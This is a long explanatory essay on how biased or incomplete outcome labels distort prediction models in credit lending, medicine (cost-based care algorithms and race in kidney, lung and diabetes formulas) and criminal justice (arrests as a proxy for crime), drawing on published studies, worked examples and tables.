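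Blattner and Nelson also considered errors in the label. Payday lenders often do not report missed payments to the main credit bureaus, so the records may omit more defaults by their customers. When the researchers added data on payday loans to their models, the gap in accuracy did not shrink. Other errors remain possible. The researchers cite evidence that forbearance, an agreement to pause payments, is more common among low-income borrowers and in areas with more minority residents. A pause can keep a missed payment off the record, which would make these groups look safer than they are.

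Noise in a score hurts good applicants even if the score is right on average. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender estimates an applicant's creditworthiness as

w × score + (1 − w) × group average,

where w is larger when the score is more precise. Suppose the group average is 600, the lender requires 650, and an applicant scores 700. If w is one half, the estimate is 650 and the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Making the noise in this example 2.2 times larger reduces w to 17 percent, so the estimate falls to 617 and the lender rejects the same applicant with the same score.

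Lowering the cut-off for this group would get the applicant approved, but it would also admit weaker applicants whom the lender can't distinguish from this one. Suppose 1,000 people have thin files, 800 of them would repay, and a lender needs 90 percent to repay in order to break even. Because the lender can't tell who would repay, it rejects them all. If a parity constraint forces it to approve 600 at random, about 120 will default. But suppose rent payment records identify 600 people of whom 95 percent would repay. The lender can approve those 600 without being forced to, and only 30 will default. Correcting labels would not help, because no label in this example is wrong.

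Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would raise the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, from about 35 percent. That would close about half of the gap with other applicants, and nearly half of the improvement would come from fewer rejections of people who deserved a loan. The rest of the gap would remain, partly because, in their model, minority applicants have a higher average risk of default.

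Thin credit files result partly from earlier rejections, since people who can't borrow can't build a repayment record. A lender that approves more thin-file applicants may therefore lose some accuracy now and gain better data for later decisions. Blattner and Nelson describe this cycle but do not estimate whether the later gain would outweigh the initial loss.

### Who gains from a better model?

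Even if removing bias makes AI more accurate, as the NCLC claims, making a mortgage lending model more accurate can widen the gap between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) compares traditional and machine learning predictions of default on US mortgages and finds that black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the newer models. In a simple simulation of the credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them. The main reason was that the newer models could fit more complicated patterns. Their ability to infer a borrower's race played a smaller part.

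A more accurate model can create a gap in predicted risk between two groups. Suppose an old model predicts a 10 percent risk of default for everyone in Group A and Group B, which have 100 people each. A new model predicts a 5 percent risk for half of the 200 people and a 15 percent risk for the other half. If 60 people in Group A and 40 in Group B are in the safer half, the average predicted risk becomes 9 percent for A and 11 percent for B, even though the new predictions are more accurate for both groups.

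Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found the opposite effect. They compared a widely used credit score with their own machine learning model of consumer default. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and it improved these groups' standing relative to others. They attribute its advantage to better handling of low-quality data. The two studies used different populations and different starting models, which may account for much of the disagreement. A new model helps or hurts a group depending on whether the old one overestimated or underestimated its risk.

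### Do scores exaggerate the risk of minority borrowers?

If credit scores were generally too harsh on black Americans, black borrowers should default less often than white borrowers with the same score. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit reports to census and tax records for more than 25 million people and found the reverse. These are the shares of people with a score of 650 who fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years:

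| Group | Fell behind |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

People with the same score also fell behind at different rates depending on class. At a score of 650, 54 percent of people from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43 percent from the richest fifth. The racial differences also appeared among people with no late payments on file. The average score was 621 for Black Americans and 719 for white Americans. Bakker and colleagues calculate that using race to predict delinquency as accurately as possible would widen this gap from about 100 points to about 130.

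VantageScore's own researchers had reported in 2022 that the score showed no such bias, but they had estimated each person's race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and concluded that the ZIP code method was the main reason the two studies differed. Their own data on race came from people's census answers, which are much better evidence.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate, apparently because the lender's risk score underestimated black borrowers' risk. Correcting the score would lower the approval rate for black applicants by more than 3 percentage points and raise their interest rates. It would also raise approval rates for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants by about 1 point.

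A score can overstate a group's creditworthiness on average and still be too low for many of its good borrowers. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that when groups differ in underlying risk, noise alone can produce different default rates at the same score. When a score is noisy, some people at 650 should be higher and some should be lower. If one group has a larger share of risky borrowers, more of its members at 650 will have scores that are too high. The same noise also gives some of its safe borrowers scores that are too low.

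Bakker and colleagues also compared the earlier scores of people with the same later repayment record, and again found gaps between groups. A critic can cite these gaps as evidence that scores are unfair to disadvantaged people who repay, while a defender can cite the table above as evidence that scores are generous to disadvantaged people. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no imperfect score can pass both tests when the groups' recorded base rates differ.

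### What default rates cannot settle

Even if every group with a score of 650 defaulted at the same rate, the label could still be biased. The developer trains and checks the score using recorded delinquencies, so an error in what counts as a delinquency affects both the training and the check. At the British lender, for example, borderline immigrants and borderline UK-born applicants defaulted at nearly the same rate, but the immigrants were almost four times as profitable.

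Unequal default rates have the same limitation. In the American data, the most common delinquencies among young adults were on bills rather than loans. Bakker and colleagues found that more than 36 percent of black 30-year-olds had an overdue bill in collection for a service such as phone, television, gas or electricity, and 24 percent had an overdue medical bill. Almost none were behind on a mortgage. An unpaid phone bill is correctly recorded as a delinquency, but a mortgage lender wants to predict whether the applicant will repay a mortgage.

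Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a score of 650, and 10 in each group would default on a mortgage. If 61 people in the first group and 47 in the second fall behind on a bill of any kind, the score is too lenient on the first group as a predictor of missed bills, but equally accurate for both as a predictor of mortgage default. By the criterion of Mhasawade and colleagues, missed bills would be a biased label if, among people who would repay a mortgage, one group was more likely to miss a bill.

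There is some evidence that phone bills don't explain the whole difference. Bakker and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which black borrowers also fell behind on mortgages more often than white borrowers with similar scores. Those studies, however, leave out applicants who didn't receive a mortgage.

A difference in repayment can also be real and have unjust causes. Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps in delinquency, and that more than half of the variation in delinquency between hometowns comes from growing up there, which nobody chooses. But if people from one town do miss more payments, a model that predicts this is learning from correct labels. Lenders or governments may still decide to help these borrowers, but they should then expect some loss of accuracy.

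### What constraints cost lenders

Kozodoi and colleagues tested a range of debiasing methods on seven credit datasets and measured profit as well as accuracy. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination "to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost". Methods that built fairness into training offered a good balance between fairness and profit. The conclusion is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which closing the first part of a gap required giving up much less than closing the last part.

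The lending studies recommend equalized odds over demographic parity. If groups repay at different rates, approving equal shares of each will produce more defaults in one of them. Those defaults cost the lender money and leave borrowers with debts they can't pay and worse credit records. The argument is sound when the repayment labels are right, but when labels are flipped, as in the hiring example, demographic parity can be the better choice.

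*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a bank whose data show men and women repaying loans at different rates, which could reflect a real difference or a faulty measurement. As the researchers made the measurement more faulty, the model's true accuracy steadily fell. The only two remedies that worked were leaving gender out of the model and adjusting its outputs to satisfy demographic parity.

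The measured loss from debiasing also depends on whether the lender counts early defaults or long-run profit, as the British company's results show. For an ordinary bank with sound records, a measured loss is more likely to be real.

A lender that suspects some of its labels are wrong might try to clean them without collecting new information. A common technique is to train a model and delete as "noise" the records whose labels it confidently predicts to be wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) applied this to consumer loans and found that it removed default labels at significantly different rates depending on the borrower's income. It also found that models missed a much larger share of defaults among high-income borrowers. A default by a high-income borrower may well contradict the model's prediction, but it can still be real. Deleting such records would make the remaining data easier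 to predict, so measured accuracy could rise while the lender became worse at recognizing risky high-income borrowers.

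## What do studies of health care show?

Hospitals have a harder problem than lenders because their records mostly show the care people received, such as visits, tests, diagnoses and bills. Someone who is ill but rarely sees a doctor has few of these records, so a model trained on them may predict treatment better than it predicts illness.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for care management programs. These programs give people with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools like this to about 200 million Americans a year.

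The researchers obtained the medical records, insurance claims and algorithm scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm scores each patient once a year, using the previous year's claims. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identifies patients in the top 3 percent for its program and asks doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

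The recorded label is the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and the scores are close to calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3 percent, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, kidney function and anemia.

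Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they used more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including difficulties with transport, work or childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill black patients are.

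The researchers simulated a program without the gap in health to see how much the gap affected enrolment. They replaced the healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the top 3 percent rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real model probably could not raise it that much, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

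A more practical test was to train new models on different labels. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three in the same way, without race, and tested them on patients held out of the training data. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
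|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who tested these models on total cost would conclude that switching to predicting chronic conditions made the algorithm worse, because the patients it selects account for 27 percent less of the spending. The developer would find a 41 percent improvement from the same switch by testing on chronic conditions instead.

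None of these models had a fairness constraint. Demographic parity would have made the original algorithm worse for black patients. They made up 12 percent of the yearly patient records but 17.7 percent of those the algorithm scored in the top 3 percent, so taking 3 percent of each group would have cut the number of black patients selected from about 530 to about 360. Parity rests on the assumption that the groups have equal needs, but here black patients were sicker.

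The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the algorithm's inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. Some of that reduction was to be expected, because the new label includes health, which the test also measures.

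Doctors had not made up for the faulty label. Black patients were 19.2 percent of those who enrolled in the program, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised their share to 26.9 percent.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A program like this should enrol the people it will help most, and health systems assume these are the people with the greatest needs. But someone with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a nurse's attention than someone with one uncontrolled condition. Cost would be a better label if the program were meant to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programs don't reduce overall costs. The programs mainly prevent emergencies, which is an argument for using avoidable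 cost as the label.

### Patients' reports instead of radiologists' grades

A model can also detect illness that the standard medical measure misses. Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the scale may not measure some of the damage.

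American researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people for training and tested the network on 1,295 other people. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than everyone else's. The difference was 9.7 points when the researchers compared patients whose X-rays had received the same grade from radiologists, so the grades accounted for only 9 percent of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the difference fell to 6.1 points, 43 percent less than the original 10.6.

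A patient's report of pain can be the better label even though it depends on mood, stress and how the person uses a pain scale. The network's only input is the X-ray, so it can learn only the part of pain that goes with something in the image. The researchers found that it also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did among patients of the same race. It therefore did more than detect from the image that a patient was black and predict more pain, though it may have done that too.

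In a more convincing experiment, they trained the network again without any black patients, so it could not learn a link between race and pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grades. At least some of what the grades miss does seem to be in the knee, and including black patients in the training set helps a network find it.

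This could affect who gets a knee replacement. If surgeons considered patients with severe pain for surgery based on a severe network score instead of a severe X-ray grade, the share of black patients' knees that qualified would double from 11 to 22 percent. The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative. They did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the additional patients would benefit, and they couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used. The network also accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in pain, and the grades for 10 percent.

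### Illness that nobody tests for

Patients who are never tested create a different problem. Nobody knows whether they have the illness, but a database of diagnoses will show none for them, and a developer will usually treat that as a negative label. Undertesting therefore causes some sick patients to be labeled as healthy.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors test 400 people in Group A and find 80 of the cases. In Group B, where fewer people have a regular doctor, they test 100 and find 40. A model trained on everyone's diagnoses will estimate the risk at 8 percent in Group A and 4 percent in Group B, although the true risk is 10 percent in both. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer people in Group B, and the next records will show even fewer cases there.

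The developer could try to avoid this by excluding everyone without a test. That replaces label bias with selective labels and reverses the direction of the error. Among people who were tested, 20 percent of Group A and 40 percent of Group B had the disease, because doctors tested only the people in Group B who already looked ill. The same records can therefore make Group B appear half as sick as Group A or twice as sick, depending on whether the developer includes untested people.

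Undertesting may also have affected the health label in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Black patients had more active illnesses than white patients but fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If doctors missed more conditions in Black patients, the true health gap at a given score would be even larger than 4.8 to 3.8. Laboratory results are a useful check because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

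### Does removing race remove bias?

Many medical formulas have used the patient's race, and a strong movement to remove it began around 2020. The cost algorithm shows that leaving race out doesn't guarantee fairness, since it never used race. Adding race would hardly have helped either, because the scores were already about right for cost in both groups.

Including race as an input can help when a model's other features are flawed. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied the prediction of colorectal cancer, for which family history is a known risk factor. They used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69 percent of them black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent) and more likely to say they didn't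 know, even though they developed the cancer slightly more often.

White participants who reported a family history had 1.7 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years compared with those who did not. Among black participants, a reported family history made no difference. A model that ignores race has to use one odds ratio for everyone, and its estimate was about 1.3, which is too low for white participants and too high for black participants. The model also treats the lack of a reported family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups. It underestimated black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk.

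When Zink and colleagues let the model use race, its risk estimates were better calibrated for both groups. It ranked people by risk only slightly better. The chance that it ranked a person who developed cancer above one who did not rose from 60.6 to 61.3 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on screening could be larger, because black participants made up 66 percent of the higher-risk half under the race-blind model and 74 percent under the adjusted one. Removing race here would deny care to black patients, which is what critics often fear race adjustment will do.

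Forgotten or unrecorded relatives can't be the whole explanation. If they were, people who did report a family history should still have had a clearly higher risk, but black participants who reported one did not. Probably either some of the positive reports were wrong too, or other causes of cancer mattered more in this group. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting could contribute, and found similar results when they coded the answers differently.

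Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may not improve predictions when the label is biased. In the undertesting example, a model that uses each person's group will estimate Group B's risk at 4 percent. A model that can't distinguish the groups will estimate 6 percent for everyone, which is closer to Group B's true risk. The researchers reduced this danger in their own study by taking cancer cases from state registries and death records as well as surveys, and by checking other definitions of the outcome.

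### One faulty instrument, two kinds of error

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It is more likely to read too high in people with darker skin. This error can cause feature bias or label bias, depending on how a developer uses the reading.

Suppose the device is accurate for Group A but always reads 3 points too high for Group B. A hospital uses the reading at admission to predict which patients will die within a month. Deaths are recorded correctly, so only the feature is wrong. A Group B patient with a reading of 92 percent has a true level of 89 percent, and is in more danger than a Group A patient with the same reading. As with family history, a model that knows the patient's group can correct for this.

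Now suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will develop low oxygen overnight, and it defines low oxygen as a reading below 90 percent. A patient in Group B whose true level falls to 88 percent will have a reading of 91, so the record won't show low oxygen. Including the patient's group in the model now does harm, because the model will underestimate how often people in Group B have low oxygen, and nurses who rely on it will check them less often.

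A fairness constraint may not solve this. Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem assumes that label errors occur at random among qualified people, but the oximeter misses every patient in Group B with a true level between 87 and 90 percent and none below 87. A model trained on these labels can learn to recognize the most severe cases in Group B but overlook the milder ones.

A laboratory test of blood from an artery gives a better label. But the hospital can't rely on the tests it already has on file, because doctors mostly order them for patients who look ill. It would need to test some patients chosen at random, or at least some whose oximeter readings looked normal. The oximeter's error is hardest to notice if the model predicts tonight's readings from this morning's, because the same error is then in both the feature and the label. The model can be very accurate on the records while missing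 the same patients the device misses.

### Kidney formulas: what happened when race came out

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. At the same measured GFR, black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine levels on average than other participants, so a widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate for black patients by 1.159.

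This adjustment could determine whether a patient was diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. A value below 60 is one of the criteria for the disease, and a patient whose estimate would otherwise be 55 had a reported value of 64 if the laboratory listed them as black. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review of such formulas, describes how the higher values delayed black patients' diagnoses and their eligibility for transplants.

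Researchers could check how removing race affected accuracy because some studies had measured GFR directly. The group that developed the 2009 formula compared several versions on 4,050 people, 579 of them black. One version dropped the race multiplier, as some hospitals had done. For its 2021 formula, the group refitted the equation to the original data without race. Another version added cystatin C, a blood substance whose level depends less on race. The table gives the typical error in millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) and the share of estimates within 30 percent of the measured value.

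| Formula | Typical error, black participants | Typical error, others | Within 30%, black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| The same formula without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
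| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race (2012) | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Refitting the creatinine formula without race made it slightly less accurate overall. The share of estimates within 30 percent of the measured value rose by 2 percentage points for black participants and fell by 3 for everyone else, a loss of about 2 points across this sample. The difference between the two groups' typical errors more than doubled, from 3.2 to about 7.6. For black participants, the typical error was about as large as before but in the opposite direction.

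Overestimating kidney function can delay treatment and a place on a transplant list, while underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or to a doctor withholding a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. The researchers estimated that the 2021 creatinine formula would raise the number of black adults in the United States with chronic kidney disease from 4.6 to 5.2 million and lower the number of other adults with it from 25.2 to 22.0 million.

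Adding cystatin C restored most of the accuracy the formula had lost. The new formula with creatinine and cystatin C but not race was more accurate for both groups than the old formula with creatinine and race. It was still a little less accurate for non-black participants than the 2012 formula, which used creatinine, cystatin C and race. As with thin credit files, a better measurement helped more than any choice about how to treat the groups.

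In 2020, two American kidney organizations set up a task force on whether kidney function formulas should include race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, its main recommendation was that every US laboratory immediately adopt the race-free 2021 creatinine formula. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* discusses contrary evidence from a separate analysis by Hsu and colleagues, who found that removing race from creatinine formulas caused larger errors and systematic misclassification, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine. They too thought cystatin C was the promising way to do without race.

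*GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a review from January 2026, notes that the studies behind GFR formulas typically left out cancer patients. It also describes two newer European formulas. The one based on creatinine was developed without any black patients, while the one based on cystatin C included them and, according to its developers, was more accurate than other common formulas.

### Lung formulas: what counts as normal?

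Lung function has no equivalent of measured GFR. A patient blows into a spirometer, which records how much air comes out and how fast, and the doctor compares the result with what is normal for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative published equations that also took race into account and set a lower normal value for black patients. In 2022, it released new equations without race, which use the same data and amount to a weighted average across racial groups.

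The older lung function equations, which adjust for race, are correct if healthy black people really have lower lung function. But some of the supposedly healthy people used to develop the equations may have had undetected lung damage. If that damage was more common among black participants, the equations treated part of a health problem as normal, and race adjustment would look accurate when tested on those same people.

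In a study of 369,077 people, the two versions predicted later illness and death about equally well. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, their scores never differed by more than about 1 point. The predictions covered breathing problems, hospital admissions, new cases of asthma, and deaths, including deaths among people waiting for a lung transplant.

The effect on decisions was much larger. The new equations could change whether 12.5 million people in the United States count as having impaired breathing. Recorded cases of one type of impairment would rise 141 percent among black people and fall 69 percent among white people. Yearly disability payments could rise by about $1.1 billion for black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. Some of the changes would hurt black people. About 750,000 black adults could become ineligible for firefighting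 jobs, and surgeons may be less willing to remove a lung tumour from a patient whose lungs appear weaker.

The two findings are compatible. Lowering every black patient's result by a similar proportion leaves black patients in nearly the same order, so a measure of ranking barely changes, but it moves many of them across the fixed cutoff for impairment. The new equations identified more of the black patients who went on to have problems, but also raised more false alarms among black patients. The reverse happened for white patients. Accuracy can't determine which version is right, because that depends on whether the newly identified patients have real disease, which the researchers say needs further study.

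Medical organizations have mostly chosen the race-neutral approach. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against using race, citing the underdiagnosis of lung disease in black patients. According to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments*, doctors and researchers also persuaded the American Medical Association to change its guides for rating impairment, which affect disability benefits and workers' compensation.

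### How much does race add?

New guidelines for predicting heart disease also leave out race. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion article by an internal medicine doctor, welcomes the change. The doctor describes dreading the moment in an appointment when the software asked whether the patient was "Black, White, or other".

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) questions four common arguments for removing race from risk formulas: that race is a social concept, that it has no established causal link to the disease, that using it may worsen inequality, and that many people find it offensive. The first two seem to be weak objections to using race for prediction. A postcode is also a social invention, and it can still help predict who will fall ill. The strength of the inequality argument depends on the formula, since removing race would reduce cancer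 screening for black patients but help doctors diagnose their kidney disease sooner. Offence is a real harm, but it can be weighed against any benefit to patients from including race.

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that gain. They used a national health survey of about 18,000 adults that includes laboratory tests, so their results should depend less on who gets to see a doctor than results based on hospital records. A model based on age and body mass index was badly miscalibrated. Among Asian Americans it assigned a 1 percent risk of diabetes, about 2 percent had the disease. Among white people it assigned a 2 percent risk, just under 1.5 percent did. Adding family history, income, insurance and other facts did not solve the problem, but adding race largely did.

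Even so, the better model changed few decisions. Coots and colleagues assume that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening, which makes screening worthwhile for anyone with a risk above about 1.5 percent. Most people are well above or well below that line whichever model a doctor uses:

| Group | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person from using race |
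|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The dollar figures assume that a screening costs $100, including the patient's time. They are small partly because the people whose recommendation changes have risks close to the screening threshold. For example, someone with a true risk of 2 percent whom the race-blind model puts at 1 percent misses a screening worth $140, a net loss of $40. Coots and colleagues conclude that the benefit of using race may not justify doing so if, for example, it would damage trust in medicine.

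If care were scarce and the health system could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would be a risk of about 6 percent, and a person at that cut-off would gain about $320 from a screening after its cost. Giving a place to the wrong person would then matter much more, and Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would benefit minority patients about ten times as much as when screening is not limited. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), their later paper on heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, also suggests that race may be more valuable for rationing. Its estimates assume that the models using race are accurate, which a hospital would have to check before applying them to a group that its doctors seldom test.

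## What do studies of criminal justice show?

Judges in many American courts see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant, and some police departments have used software to choose where to patrol. These tools are meant to predict crime, but no database lists every crime and who committed it, so developers train them on arrests or on the crimes that police know about. An offence leads to an arrest only if police learn of it, identify the offender and decide to act. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims had reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

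These missing arrests make arrest a biased label only if police are more likely to arrest members of one group than members of another for the same offence. That depends heavily on the offence.

### Drug offences

Drug offences leave the most room for bias because they rarely have a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records with survey data in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the city's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each small square of the map used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two mostly non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times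 as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large seller of policing software, on the Oakland records to see which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes to predict the next day's crime rate in each square, and police give extra attention to the squares with the highest predictions. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. The location of past arrests in Oakland was enough to produce this disparity, though PredPol has argued that its software can't violate civil rights in the way critics fear because it uses no data on race (The Markup, 2021).

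The disparity can also grow. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and police record 60 in the first and 50 in the second. They send extra patrols to the first district and find 20 percent more crime there. The next year, they record 72 offences in the first district and 50 in the second, though drug use hasn't changed. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20 percent to the recorded crimes in each flagged square and feeding the results back into the algorithm. Over the year, the gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged squares and elsewhere widened compared with a run that left out the extra crimes.

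The researchers replied to several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Critics pointed out that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because a health survey gives an independent measure of drug use, which most crimes lack. Critics also objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. The researchers replied that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than selling. That still leaves about a third of the incidents, and dealing may really be concentrated in a few places. The survey estimates also apply national data to local residents, so they would miss a local cluster of heavy use. These weaknesses could explain some of the difference between the two maps, but hardly a 200-fold difference.

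The study is weaker evidence about what police software did in practice. The researchers did not have PredPol's actual predictions for any city, and the 20 percent increase was an assumption. Feedback should also be weaker for a crime such as burglary, which police usually record because a victim calls, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Lum and Isaac point out that victims' reports can be biased too, because some communities trust the police less than others.

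If drug use is about equal across groups, the main assumption behind the recovery theorem holds, but a fairness constraint would still correct only part of the error. As in the earlier example of managers who disliked one college, the label errors depend on a feature in the model's data, in this case location. Demographic parity could equalize how often the software targets black and white residents, but within each group the software would still send patrols to the places where police had made arrests before. Survey estimates of drug use would be a better label.

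### Violent offences

Victims of violence have usually seen the offender, so their descriptions can be used to check arrest records. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report, compares FBI arrest data with a survey of about 151,000 households. The survey includes victims' descriptions of offenders, including for crimes not reported to the police. "Serious" crimes here are rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and the wider category adds simple assault, which is less severe.

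| Crimes and group | Share of offenders victims described | Share of offenders in incidents reported to police | Share of people arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal violence, black | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| All nonfatal violence, white | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| All nonfatal violence, Hispanic | 14% | 13% | 18% |
| Serious nonfatal violence, black | 36% | 43% | 36% |
| Serious nonfatal violence, white | 44% | 41% | 39% |
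| Serious nonfatal violence, Hispanic | 16% | 12% | 21% |

Black people were 13 percent of the US population, but 36 percent of people arrested for serious violence and 36 percent of the offenders victims described. For serious violence, neither black nor white people's share of arrests differed significantly from their share of offenders. In the wider category of violence, white people made up a significantly smaller share of arrests than of the offenders victims described. Most of that difference arises before the police are involved, because victims were more likely to report incidents with black offenders. Among reported incidents, black and white people's shares of arrests were close to their shares of offenders.

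Hispanic people made up a larger share of arrests than of described offenders in both categories. This could reflect bias in policing, but victims often couldn't tell whether an offender was Hispanic. If they described some Hispanic offenders as white, that would also inflate the white share of described offenders, and could explain up to about half of the white difference in the wider category. The survey also can't cover murder, and victims gave no race or ethnicity for the offender in 14 percent of incidents.

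Matching national shares can also conceal large errors that cancel out. Fogliato and colleagues looked for these in police reports of about 3.5 million violent crimes in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They used incidents with one offender and one victim, both recorded as black or white, and calculated how often police made an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within a state |
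|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than black offenders, the opposite of what the Oakland data would lead one to expect. Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were black. In Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were black. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with black offenders and 5 percent of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulls down the statewide rate for black offenders.

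Fogliato and colleagues discuss two possible reasons for low arrest rates in such places. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police departments may also record crimes differently. So a lower arrest rate for black offenders may mean that victims in black communities get less protection, and it is not evidence that the police treat those communities well.

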